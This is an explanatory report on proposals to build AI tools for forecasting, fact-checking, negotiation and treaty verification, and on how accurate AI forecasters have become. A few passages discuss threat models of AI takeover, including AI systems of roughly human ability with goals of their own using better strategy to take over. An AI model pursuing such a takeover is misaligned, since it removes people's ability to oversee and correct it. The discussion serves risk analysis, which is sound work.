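# Using AI to speed up AI strategy, governance and collective decision-making

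## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. AI strategy is the thinking behind that governance, about what governments, companies and others should want from AI development and which of their choices would achieve it. Since 2024 a fairly small number of researchers, many of them at or close to two non-profits, Forethought and the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), have proposed building AI tools to help with both. The tools would forecast events, check claims, brief decision-makers, look for deals between parties and help large groups settle on a common position.

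The proposals stem from a worry that governance moves too slowly to keep up with AI. The European Commission, for example, proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Union adopted it in 2024. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

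AI capabilities grew much faster over the same years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the success rate. METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate, and *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, also gave roughly four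 months. At four months per doubling, the horizon would double four times, a sixteenfold increase, in the sixteen months that the EU added to its first deadline.

METR draws its tasks mainly from software work, so the trend doesn't show how good AI has become at drafting a statute or guessing a foreign government's intentions. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models have already reached that level.

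Laws can be slow because the people in charge do not understand what is happening, or because they understand it well enough but cannot agree. The EU's postponement was a political decision, and it is far from obvious that better forecasts would have prevented it. The proposals therefore have two parts. *AI for epistemics* means AI systems and tools that help people find out what is true and judge it well. *Coordination technology* means AI tools that help groups find, agree on and keep to bargains or joint decisions.

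Most of the tools in either half would run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. Developers usually add a scaffold, a program around the model that breaks a task into steps and supplies tools, searches and prompts. The forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed 39 developers who had entered bots in its autumn 2025 tournament, and the organisers concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone is using frontier models. A small team without the means to train a model may therefore still be able to build something useful.

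### From a project list to a funded agenda

In January 2024, Lukas Finnveden's newsletter series *Project ideas* listed work that people could do to improve AI's effect on what society believes. He had in mind a world where AI transforms most of life within about ten years, and he credited many of the ideas to another researcher, Carl Shulman. He reasoned, roughly, that very few people want an AI system to seize power by force, so if one did, the most likely explanation would be that somebody had underestimated the danger. He concluded that excellent, trusted advice, given in time for the decisions that matter, would remove much of the danger.

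Finnveden did not think that such advice would arrive by default. Advanced AI might let people investigate questions carefully with little effort, and researchers can control what an AI system has read, which lets them test whether it reaches right answers on questions whose answers it has never seen. But he also expected AI to become much better than people at persuasion, and he worried that users would ask their assistants to shield them from arguments they dislike, some of which would be correct. He also raised the possibility that once people can hand every decision to AI, they will no longer need accurate beliefs to keep their influence, which would remove a long-standing incentive for good judgement.

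His projects fell into three groups: improving AI's ability to answer important questions, getting people to use and appropriately trust the results, and legislating against AI persuasion. One specific proposal was to sort training text by date, so that a model could practise forecasting events later than any text it had seen. Another was an organisation that would use AI to do for many subjects what GiveWell does for charities, and publish its research in enough detail for outsiders to check.

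Finnveden returned to the subject that August with Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which he described as a personal take. The essay added a way to choose among projects. He argued that a project is worth doing if its benefits will last, and that they will not last if the next, larger model will solve the problem anyway or if companies already have strong reasons to solve it. He thought two projects met this test: experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth where answers are hard to verify, and systems that automatically write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. He also wanted to impress particular customers, especially governments and the companies that build frontier models, so that they would start investing early.

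Finnveden wrote in the essay that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people came to hold reasonable and well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people who see a danger clearly will try to avoid it. They may not, because a company can believe that a race is dangerous and still take part if it expects its rivals to do so.

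Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt took up that problem in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Forethought published in March 2025. The paper dealt with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It kept the epistemic tools and added coordination tools: systems that negotiate on behalf of companies or states, systems that check whether parties to a treaty are complying, and monitoring that exposes dangerous activity without exposing everything else. A third group of applications targeted individual risks directly, for instance by automating AI safety research or screening for dangerous pathogens.

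Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also described ways to speed up such tools. People can collect the training data a tool will need, or define a test for developers to aim at. They can build scaffolds, even ones that the next generation of models will make obsolete, if the months of extra performance come at an important time. They can also persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to the right applications. Where the obstacle is something other than AI, they can improve the interface, build a trusted brand or prepare an institution to adopt the tool. A team can usually do these things without asking permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often takes consensus. This difference is a large part of the argument for building such tools before riskier capabilities arrive.

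In their judgement, perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and more than half might reasonably do so later. They also acknowledged risks in the half they had added. Tools that help groups coordinate can help a small clique take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

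The Future of Life Foundation next offered to pay people to build prototypes. On 19 May 2025 Oliver Sourbut, who works there, posted the call for its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The foundation paid each fellow between $25,000 and $50,000 for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, and offered a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. It described the programme as a cross between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows would draw up plans, build prototypes and present them to possible funders, including the foundation. The foundation had the same motive as Forethought, and its announcement called the fellowship potentially "decisive in averting existential risk".

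### Five families of tools

By early 2026 the agenda had a rationale and a first group of builders, but it lacked a description of the finished products. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), whose overview appeared on 5 February, provided one. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), the forum post that introduced the first set of sketches, shows how closely Forethought works with the foundation that ran the fellowship. Vaintrob, listed as Lizka, co-wrote it with Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut, who comes from that foundation. The overview acknowledges Finnveden.

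The series covers nineteen tools in five families. The table gives one tool from each.

| Family | Purpose | One tool |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Make it easy to know what is trustworthy, and reward honesty | *Community notes for everything*: content that may mislead comes with context that a large share of readers find helpful |
| Angels-on-the-shoulder | Help a person decide better in the moment | *Guardian angels*: a program runs in the background and warns users who are about to do something they might regret |
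| Strategic awareness | Show people what is going on around them | *Ambient superforecasting*: a user types a question, as into a search engine, and gets probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters |
| Coordination tech | Make agreement faster and cheaper | *Automated negotiation*: AI systems bargain for each party while a trusted neutral system uses confidential information to find a deal |
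| Assurance and privacy | Let people share sensitive facts with a trusted intermediary and nobody else | *Confidential monitoring and verification*: the intermediary checks what a deal requires without disclosing the underlying information |

The families are meant to support one another. Suppose two governments are considering a joint limit on a dangerous line of AI research. They might use forecasts to see what the research is likely to lead to, and automated negotiation to find terms that both prefer to continuing it. But neither will sign unless it can tell whether the other complies, and neither will open its laboratories to a rival's inspectors, so without the verification tool the forecasts and negotiation may not produce an agreement. That tool is also further from use, since a forecasting bot can be running next week but a monitor that two hostile states both trust would take longer.

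Forethought presents the sketches as early and expects that, in some cases, the most sensible technologies will look quite different from them. The sketches are best read as design briefs, and evidence that a tool works has to come from other sources.

Forethought's follow-up article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, discusses what is holding the tools back. Forethought says the models were too weak two years earlier, but the larger obstacle now is that nobody has done the development work. It thinks a number of applications could be highly useful today if somebody built them. It expects the main obstacle to change again as AI takes over more of the research and programming. Computing power, trust and the supply of questions with known answers that can be used to test the tools would then matter more.

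If a team could build these tools now and hardly anyone has, a sceptic might suspect that hardly anyone wants them. Forethought treats adoption as a possible bottleneck and suggests giving people early versions before the tools are very good. Whether there is demand will only become clear once people have tried them.

### What the fellowship produced

The public results of the 2025 fellowship are prototypes and presentations. The clearest account of what happened afterwards is an unsigned reply beneath an article in Forethought's newsletter, evidently from someone at the foundation. The writer said that several projects from the 2025 group were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, but did not list them or give figures for their use. Asked about work on scenario planning, the writer pointed to Deep Future as a concrete project. The foundation was considering further fellowships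 but had not decided.

This is thin evidence of success, because continued support from a project's first funder shows that the funder is still interested, not that the project improves anyone's decisions. In the same exchange, a reader suggested that much depends on whether people trust the models not to be subtly biased, and the writer conceded that this could still hold some applications back. A reader then objected that even if the underlying model is perfectly fair, half of the people such tools must win over may think it biased to the left, and the other half may think it biased to the right. This objection is harder to answer, and a prototype can't do so by itself.

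The foundation has kept spending anyway. In December 2025 two of its staff, Goldhaber and Sourbut, writing in a personal capacity, proposed a larger project in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*: shared infrastructure that would strengthen existing sources of knowledge such as Wikipedia and AI advisers. On 4 June 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced a prize competition for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases. The foundation set three test cases: the origin of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, and the effect of eggs on health.

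The COVID-19 case shows why people might want help, since six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude (FLF, 2026). FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes, and on 1 October 2026 it announced that it had awarded more than that. It also expects to use the winning methods in its own planning, where it thinks good work could redirect millions of dollars a year.

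### Older traditions behind the tools

Little of this technology began with people worried about extinction, and forecasting research is the clearest example. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades measuring how well people predict political events before anyone tested language models on the task. Forethought's August 2024 essay lists his work with AI forecasters among its predecessors, along with a series of Metaculus tournaments open only to bots. Metaculus says forecasting helps with planning, risk assessment and decision-making, and its questions cover science, health and geopolitics as well as AI.

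Another source is digital democracy, whose practitioners build online tools that let many citizens deliberate and influence decisions. In Taiwan, organisers of a 2015 public consultation on Uber used Polis, a program that lets participants vote on one another's short statements and then groups the participants by how they voted. The sketch of "community notes for everything" extends a system already used on the social network X, where volunteers add context to misleading posts. People in this tradition mostly want to improve public decisions and give more people a say in them. Some also worry about existential risk, but many have no particular view on it.

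The case for a given tool therefore need not depend on the case for existential risk. A city council can use a good deliberation platform without having any opinion about AI takeover. But the two groups may want different things built first. Somebody who fears a catastrophe within a few years will start with the few companies and governments whose mistakes could cause it. Finnveden did this, although he also wanted opposition parties to get the tools at about the same time. Somebody who comes from digital democracy is more likely to start with the public.

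## The argument for building governance tools before other AI capabilities

People who expect a catastrophe within a few years care about when these tools arrive as much as about how good they are. They want the tools in use before certain more dangerous capabilities exist. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the fullest case for this in their 2025 paper for Forethought. They did not number their premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

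1. Much of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from mistakes that people could avoid and agreements that they fail to reach.
2. AI tools can make such failures less common.
3. Deliberate work can bring the tools into use months earlier than they would otherwise arrive, and in some cases years earlier.
4. While AI is improving quickly, it matters which capabilities arrive first, so even a few months can change the outcome.
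5. Builders can do this work without first winning wide agreement.

The premises alone do not establish that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now. Someone could accept all five and still recommend 10% or 50%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt chose 30% partly because they thought the area gets too little attention for its importance. They also thought that many people could build tools in parallel, whereas people in political work compete for a few opportunities to have influence. The 30% includes people working on tools for single risks, such as automated AI safety research, so it does not estimate how many should build governance tools.

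### Putting protection first

*Differential development* means speeding up protective capabilities relative to dangerous ones. For AI, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes work on applications, which include governance tools, from work on the underlying approach to building AI, such as helping transparent kinds of AI agent win out over opaque ones.

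Speeding up one application of AI may also speed up others, since the same general model may run a forecasting bot and a hacking tool. Finnveden addressed this problem in his 2024 essay for Forethought by contrasting understanding the world, as in forecasting or geopolitical strategy, with building new technology. Engineers usually find out quickly whether something works, and they can often model it precisely and improve one part at a time. Someone forecasting a war has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Methods that help with forecasts may therefore help less with engineering. Finnveden suspected, without being confident, that the world is safer when understanding is ahead of technology.

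A hypothetical example shows how a few months could matter. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes usable in month 20. Models become good enough to support a protective tool in month 18, but somebody still has to build the tool, get it through a security review and persuade people to trust it, so it comes into use only in month 24, four months after the danger begins. If a team starts early and saves five months, people begin using the tool in month 19, one month before the danger begins. The team does this without better models, by cutting the delay between the tool becoming feasible and people using it from six months to one.

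The value of this speed-up depends on when the danger arrives. Saving five months changes which comes first only if the danger arrives in the five months before the tool would otherwise have come into use. If the danger came in month 15, the tool would still be late, though by four months instead of nine. If it came in month 30, the tool would have been on time anyway. If the danger is equally likely to come in any month of a five-year period, the speed-up has about a one in twelve chance of changing the order. That may still make a small team's work very worthwhile when a catastrophe is at stake, but the benefit is considerably smaller than the example suggests.

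Another difficulty with governance tools is that they can be slow to have an effect. A tool that screens orders for dangerous DNA can protect people on its first day, but a tool that recommends a treaty in month 19 will not lead to one by month 20. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might not shorten this dramatically. A tool for treaty-making may therefore have to be in use years before the danger arrives. This is a reason to start now, but also to doubt that five months would be enough.

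MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare early for problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, or that will soon be too late to address. For example, if a group used moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, better AI would come too late to undo this, because the group would control that too. They see less reason to start early on problems that AI will soon make much easier. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, searching for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that happens.

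### Four levers

Forethought's proposals for saving those months fall into four groups. One is data and evaluation. Models learn a task from examples or from a score, and for many governance tasks people have produced neither. A team that wants AI to warn decision-makers about big mistakes could collect examples that people have already identified. A team that wants better negotiation tools could design a test of how well a tool negotiates, and a model might also be able to practise on that test automatically. To practise forecasting, a model needs events whose outcomes are not in its training data. In a podcast conversation with Moorhouse, Vaintrob suggested using obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city that nobody else tracks, because big world events are too connected to everything else.

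Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, for example by building a better scaffold. Vaintrob recalled research by the institute Epoch AI, from about late 2023, on better prompting, scaffolds and extra training for a particular task. It found that developers could fairly easily get the equivalent of a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for initial training. She was speaking from memory about the models of that time, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a team could gain now.

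The allocation of computing power will matter more as AI takes over research. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers will determine which applications improve fastest by choosing what those researchers work on. If most of them work on commercial software and none on treaty verification, verification will fall behind even though the underlying models could do it. Outsiders can only try to persuade the people who make this decision.

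Finally, a team can remove barriers to adoption. Vaintrob thinks the underlying capability often exists months before anyone has a usable product. In government the delay can be longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They suggested that governments revise their requirements, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff. Funders can also create demand by promising in advance to pay for a fact-checking tool if enough people use it.

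The levers differ in how much agreement they require. A small team can collect data or build a scaffold without anyone's permission. It can't redirect a company's computing power or rewrite a ministry's procurement rules, and nobody can use a negotiation tool alone. People building harmful tools don't need permission either, nor do well-meaning people who have misjudged what their tool will do. The claim that builders can act alone therefore applies mostly to building tools. Getting them adopted usually requires other people's agreement, and adoption took up much of the delay in the example.

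### Ignorance, haste and incentives

In his Forethought essay, Finnveden thinks an AI takeover would most likely happen because somebody underestimated the danger, and he thinks the same of most of the risk of human extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on haste. They expect AI that can do research to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people think no faster and institutions keep many of their schedules. They imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and far riskier course. Good tools could plausibly help a leader in that position who already trusted them.

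Better governance tools may not fix bad incentives. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological agreement. They may well choose AI advisers the same way. Finnveden concedes in the Forethought essay that political and self-serving pressures distort what people believe and will not disappear by themselves. Accurate beliefs alone also do not end a race between rivals.

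Both works offer a reply that depends on acting early. Finnveden suggests that people are more willing to back a new method of finding the truth before they learn that it contradicts them. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that while neither the United States nor China knows who will win a race to superintelligence, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but that once one has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

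This reply has some force, but it replaces an argument about ignorance with one about bargaining. It also depends on the winner keeping a promise after winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very challenging, though they hope AI could help with this too. Nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from error and how much from incentives. If most of it comes from incentives, forecasting and fact-checking tools will do less good than the proposals suggest, and much more will depend on tools for making and verifying agreements.

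### Markets and the next model

The AI industry has far more money than any non-profit, so a company may build a valuable tool even without philanthropic funding. Forethought worries that a philanthropist who funds a tool may only displace work that a company would have done, and that automation may soon let anyone copy the tool cheaply.

Its answer is that companies take time to respond, perhaps a year or two, and that they serve some needs badly. Vaintrob's examples were government officials, who have little to spend on technology, and public goods, which benefit everyone but which no single customer has enough reason to pay for. This is convincing for treaty verification but much less so for forecasting, which banks and insurers have reasons to buy. Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* acknowledges that investors are probably already interested in forecasting. A tool may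 also lack investors because its intended users don't much want it, in which case finishing it five months sooner won't lead them to adopt it.

Even a tool that no company would have built may soon become obsolete. AI researchers call one reason for this the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. A team might spend a year refining a forecasting scaffold and then find that the next general model forecasts better with a simple prompt. Vaintrob accepted that this can happen but still thought a temporary boost was worth having, because a single month can bring a large improvement when progress is fast. An early tool may also have lasting benefits, such as providing data or speeding up research on its successor.

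But a temporary boost protects people directly only if it comes at the critical time, and nobody knows when that will be. If the danger comes in three years, a scaffold that the next model replaces in six months will give little direct protection. Forethought sensibly concludes that builders should aim for results soon or choose work that will survive a change of model, such as a good dataset.

A tool that is soon out of date can also serve Finnveden's aim of impressing governments and AI companies early. In the Forethought essay, he only "somewhat" favoured this approach. People may base their expectations of AI on how clever the latest model seems overall, in which case demonstrating one specialised skill would change few minds.

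### Faster AI or slower AI

Success might also speed up AI as a whole and bring the dangers forward. In the example, the protective tool arrives only a month before the danger, so the gain disappears if building the tool makes the danger arrive more than a month sooner.

Forethought judges case by case whether a tool would speed up AI progress. A negotiation tool probably has a tiny effect. It may add to the excitement that attracts investment into AI, but it may also draw talented people away from making models more capable. Automated research is more worrying, because methods that automate safety research may help automate other AI research too. For such research, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the benefit of a longer wait for advanced AI. That seems the right comparison, though people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will reach different answers.

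People who think a longer wait would be very valuable may prefer to slow AI down directly, which would also reverse the order in the example. Suppose every developer stops improving its models for five months, starting in month 19. The danger then arrives in month 25 instead of month 20. The protective tool still comes into use in month 24, because models were already good enough for it in month 18 and the remaining work can continue during the pause. A pause starting in month 10 would delay the tool as well, so the danger would still come first.

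Forethought thinks that slowing dangerous developments should be part of the effort but ranks it lower. Many people are trying to advance these technologies, delay often has real downsides, and if one developer stops, another can take its place. MacAskill and Moorhouse list slowing the intelligence explosion, alongside better tools, among several ways to improve decisions. A country with a strong lead could take its time, or governments could require safety tests before release, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement. They also suggest starting the acceleration earlier, so that it is spread over a longer period and its fastest phase is less abrupt. On that view, a delay now could make things worse later.

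Industry opinion has since shifted. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes "pacing", or intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, as an idea that the big AI companies promote. The largest open question is whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI. If the companies favour pacing, slowing AI is less adversarial than Forethought supposed. The companies and their governments would still have to agree on terms and check that the others kept to them, and coordination tools might help with both.

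### Advisers that recommend a pause

The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) that AI systems might themselves propose slowing AI development. If they became good enough at strategy, he argued, they might realise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep designing more capable AI, because they are not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy, or making their successors pursue the right goals. They might then persuade people to pause, or help them do so.

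Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy but had come to think this may be too hard. High-level strategy is hard for some of the same reasons, since reality gives little feedback and developers have to rely on human judgement. But he thought strategy has a clearer target than philosophy and builds on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, set out a similar idea that depends on three conditions. People must turn to AI advisers they trust. The advisers must deserve that trust because they use reliable methods to find out what is true. They must also share enough of those methods that different advisers, and the people they advise, can rely on one another's reasoning. If these conditions hold, Goldhaber argued, the advisers would warn against an uncontrolled acceleration of AI if and only if it was dangerous, and humanity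 could coordinate around the warning.

Goldhaber imagined two ways for this to happen. In one, almost everyone has such an adviser, and people learn that the race is dangerous and that nearly everyone else agrees, which makes it much easier to demand a halt. In the other, governments use the advisers to understand what their rivals are likely to do, which makes them less likely to attack out of uncertainty. He was emphatic that nobody should build advisers to argue for a pause, because people have no reason to trust an answer that the developer fixed in advance.

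The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that shared advice would lead to coordination. Suppose two companies are racing, and each would stop if it knew the other would stop too. Honest advice to both could be enough. Now suppose each would rather carry on while the other stops. An accurate adviser loyal to either company would tell it to carry on. Goldhaber hopes that good advice for everyone would turn the second situation into the first. It would if the companies had been wrong to think that winning was worth the risk, but otherwise they would need an enforceable agreement.

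A reader who replied to Dai made the related objection that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. Another reader was more hopeful and thought an impartial system might find cooperative strategies to recommend to everyone.

Goldhaber noted that the companies building the AI advisers have a strong incentive to make them play down catastrophic risk. Dai acknowledged that the plan could backfire if AI systems of roughly human ability turn out to have goals of their own, because better strategy would help them take over. He therefore recommended it to people who are fairly confident about those systems and more worried about what comes after them.

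### When AI does the engineering

The case for starting now also depends on who will do the engineering later. As AI systems take it over, the main obstacles should become those Forethought named in its 2026 article: a lack of computing power, trust and ways to check a tool's answers.

Developers would need computing power to run the AI workers and their experiments, and perhaps to train specialised models. AI can write a program in an afternoon, but a ministry would still take time to trust it enough to rely on it. Developers would also need ground truth, meaning independent answers they can check a tool's output against. AI has become good at programming partly because it is easy to find out whether a program works. It is much harder to tell whether a new philosophical distinction clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. Human judges can judge such work for a while, but they become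 relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

These obstacles affect tools differently. Forecasting should benefit a great deal from automated development, because most forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong and a good record is easy to show. Forethought thinks automation could make matters worse for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation would make computing power matter more, and that is available to anyone who can pay for it, including people who want to pass off propaganda as fact-checking.

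Automation also changes which of the four levers a small team should use. Scaffolds lose much of their value if AI can soon produce them on request. Some data keeps its value because people can only produce it at human speed. For instance, researchers could start recording their internal discussions now, and no amount of AI labour could recreate those recordings later. Getting an institution used to an early version of a tool also takes human time.

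If the best tools require a large computing budget, a small team will have to persuade an AI company, a government or a major philanthropist to pay, and the funder's incentives may shape the tool. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives and little money could publish evaluations of the tools that richer organisations build. This would cost less than building rival tools, and it would give the richer organisations a reason to make theirs trustworthy.

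## How AI forecasting works and how accurate it is

Forecasting is the easiest of these tools to test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, announced that AI had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal the same month. Much of their dispute is about which people the AI systems competed against and on which questions.

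### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are general language models inside a scaffold, which is software built around the model. Because a model's training stops at some date, the scaffold must retrieve more recent information and help the model weigh it.

The forecasting company Cassi AI built a good example. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, passed on the company's description of its method in early 2026. Suppose somebody asks the system whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 casualties in uniform between June and September. It would go through roughly these steps:

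1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. It might ask how many soldiers died in earlier clashes and whether a ceasefire is holding.
2. The system sends the queries to a search service and collects current pages.
3. It filters the pages for relevance and date. A report from three years ago may say little about this summer.
4. Several models read what remains, and each gives a probability with its reasons. Cassi used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
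5. Another language model examines the reasons and produces a final probability.
6. If the question comes from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability, the system compares its forecast with the price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running probability and a short summary of the evidence, and revises both after each step. The system averages several runs because a single forecast can depend heavily on what its searches turn up. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast started at 50% and dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after the model found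 President Trump's executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. Several searches later, the model found that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which take years to update, and the forecast finished at 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. The average of five runs was 57%, which was on the wrong side of 50% but closer to the outcome than most of the individual runs.

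It's less clear how elaborate the scaffold has to be. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. In early 2026 this simple method tied with Cassi's for the best AI score on the institute's test. But the simple bots that Metaculus enters in its own tournaments have fallen behind more elaborate ones. Metaculus's best bot came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

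### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, and 80 of them happen. Her average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The table compares this with the scores she would have got by giving other probabilities for the same events.

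| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

She does best by giving the true frequency, so honest forecasts score better than overconfident ones. But she can't get below 0.16 without learning more about which events will happen. A forecaster with no more skill might average 0.02 on easier questions. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both forecasters answered the same questions or someone has corrected for difficulty.

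The squaring also helps to explain why averaging works. If one model gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. An average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, but it can score worse than the best forecaster alone, so adding weak forecasters eventually makes it worse. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that combining two to ten of the best bots worked better than using the top bot alone, while much larger groups did worse.

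Squared probabilities mean little to most people. In March 2026 the institute therefore adopted the Brier Index as its main measure, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explained:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100%, and always saying 50% gives 50%. The forecaster in the example gets 60%, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. This doesn't mean she was right 60% of the time. Someone who says 51% about everything that happens and 49% about everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, yet has an index of 51%.

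Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index rewards honesty as strictly as the Brier score does, but corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster maximises the expected index by forecasting 0% or 100%. With ten independent questions, the forecast that maximises it is very close to the honest one. The institute scores each system on hundreds of questions.

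### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The institute runs a test called ForecastBench, with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Epoch AI points out that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

A program generates half of the questions, called "dataset" questions, from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half, called "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether American health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of bird flu before 2026. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

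The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. For example, if the market gives an event a 90% chance and the event does not happen, the market scores 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, which is very poor on its own but 0.17 better than the market. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how well a range of forecasters did.

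*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released about two years before it, scored 0.131. The typical member of the public had ranked second to superforecasters a year earlier but had since fallen to 22nd. The paper's straight-line projection has AI matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

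By March 2026 the scores were 0.086 and 0.103, or 70.6% and 67.9% on the new index. The expected date of parity moved to May 2027, partly because a linear trend on one scale is curved on the other. The institute announced parity in July 2026, ten months earlier than that estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on statistical tests comparing each leading system with the superforecasters. Each test produces a p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the observed difference if the two were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only when the p-value is below 0.05. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because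 a test with limited data can easily miss a modest difference.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these questions closer to human forecasting because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favour machines that can quickly look up many figures.

It cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical link to that group grows less reliable with time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also noted that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

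### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, was that the institute was comparing steadily improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The human forecasters had also worked mostly alone and done little to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and in earlier trials teams beat individuals.

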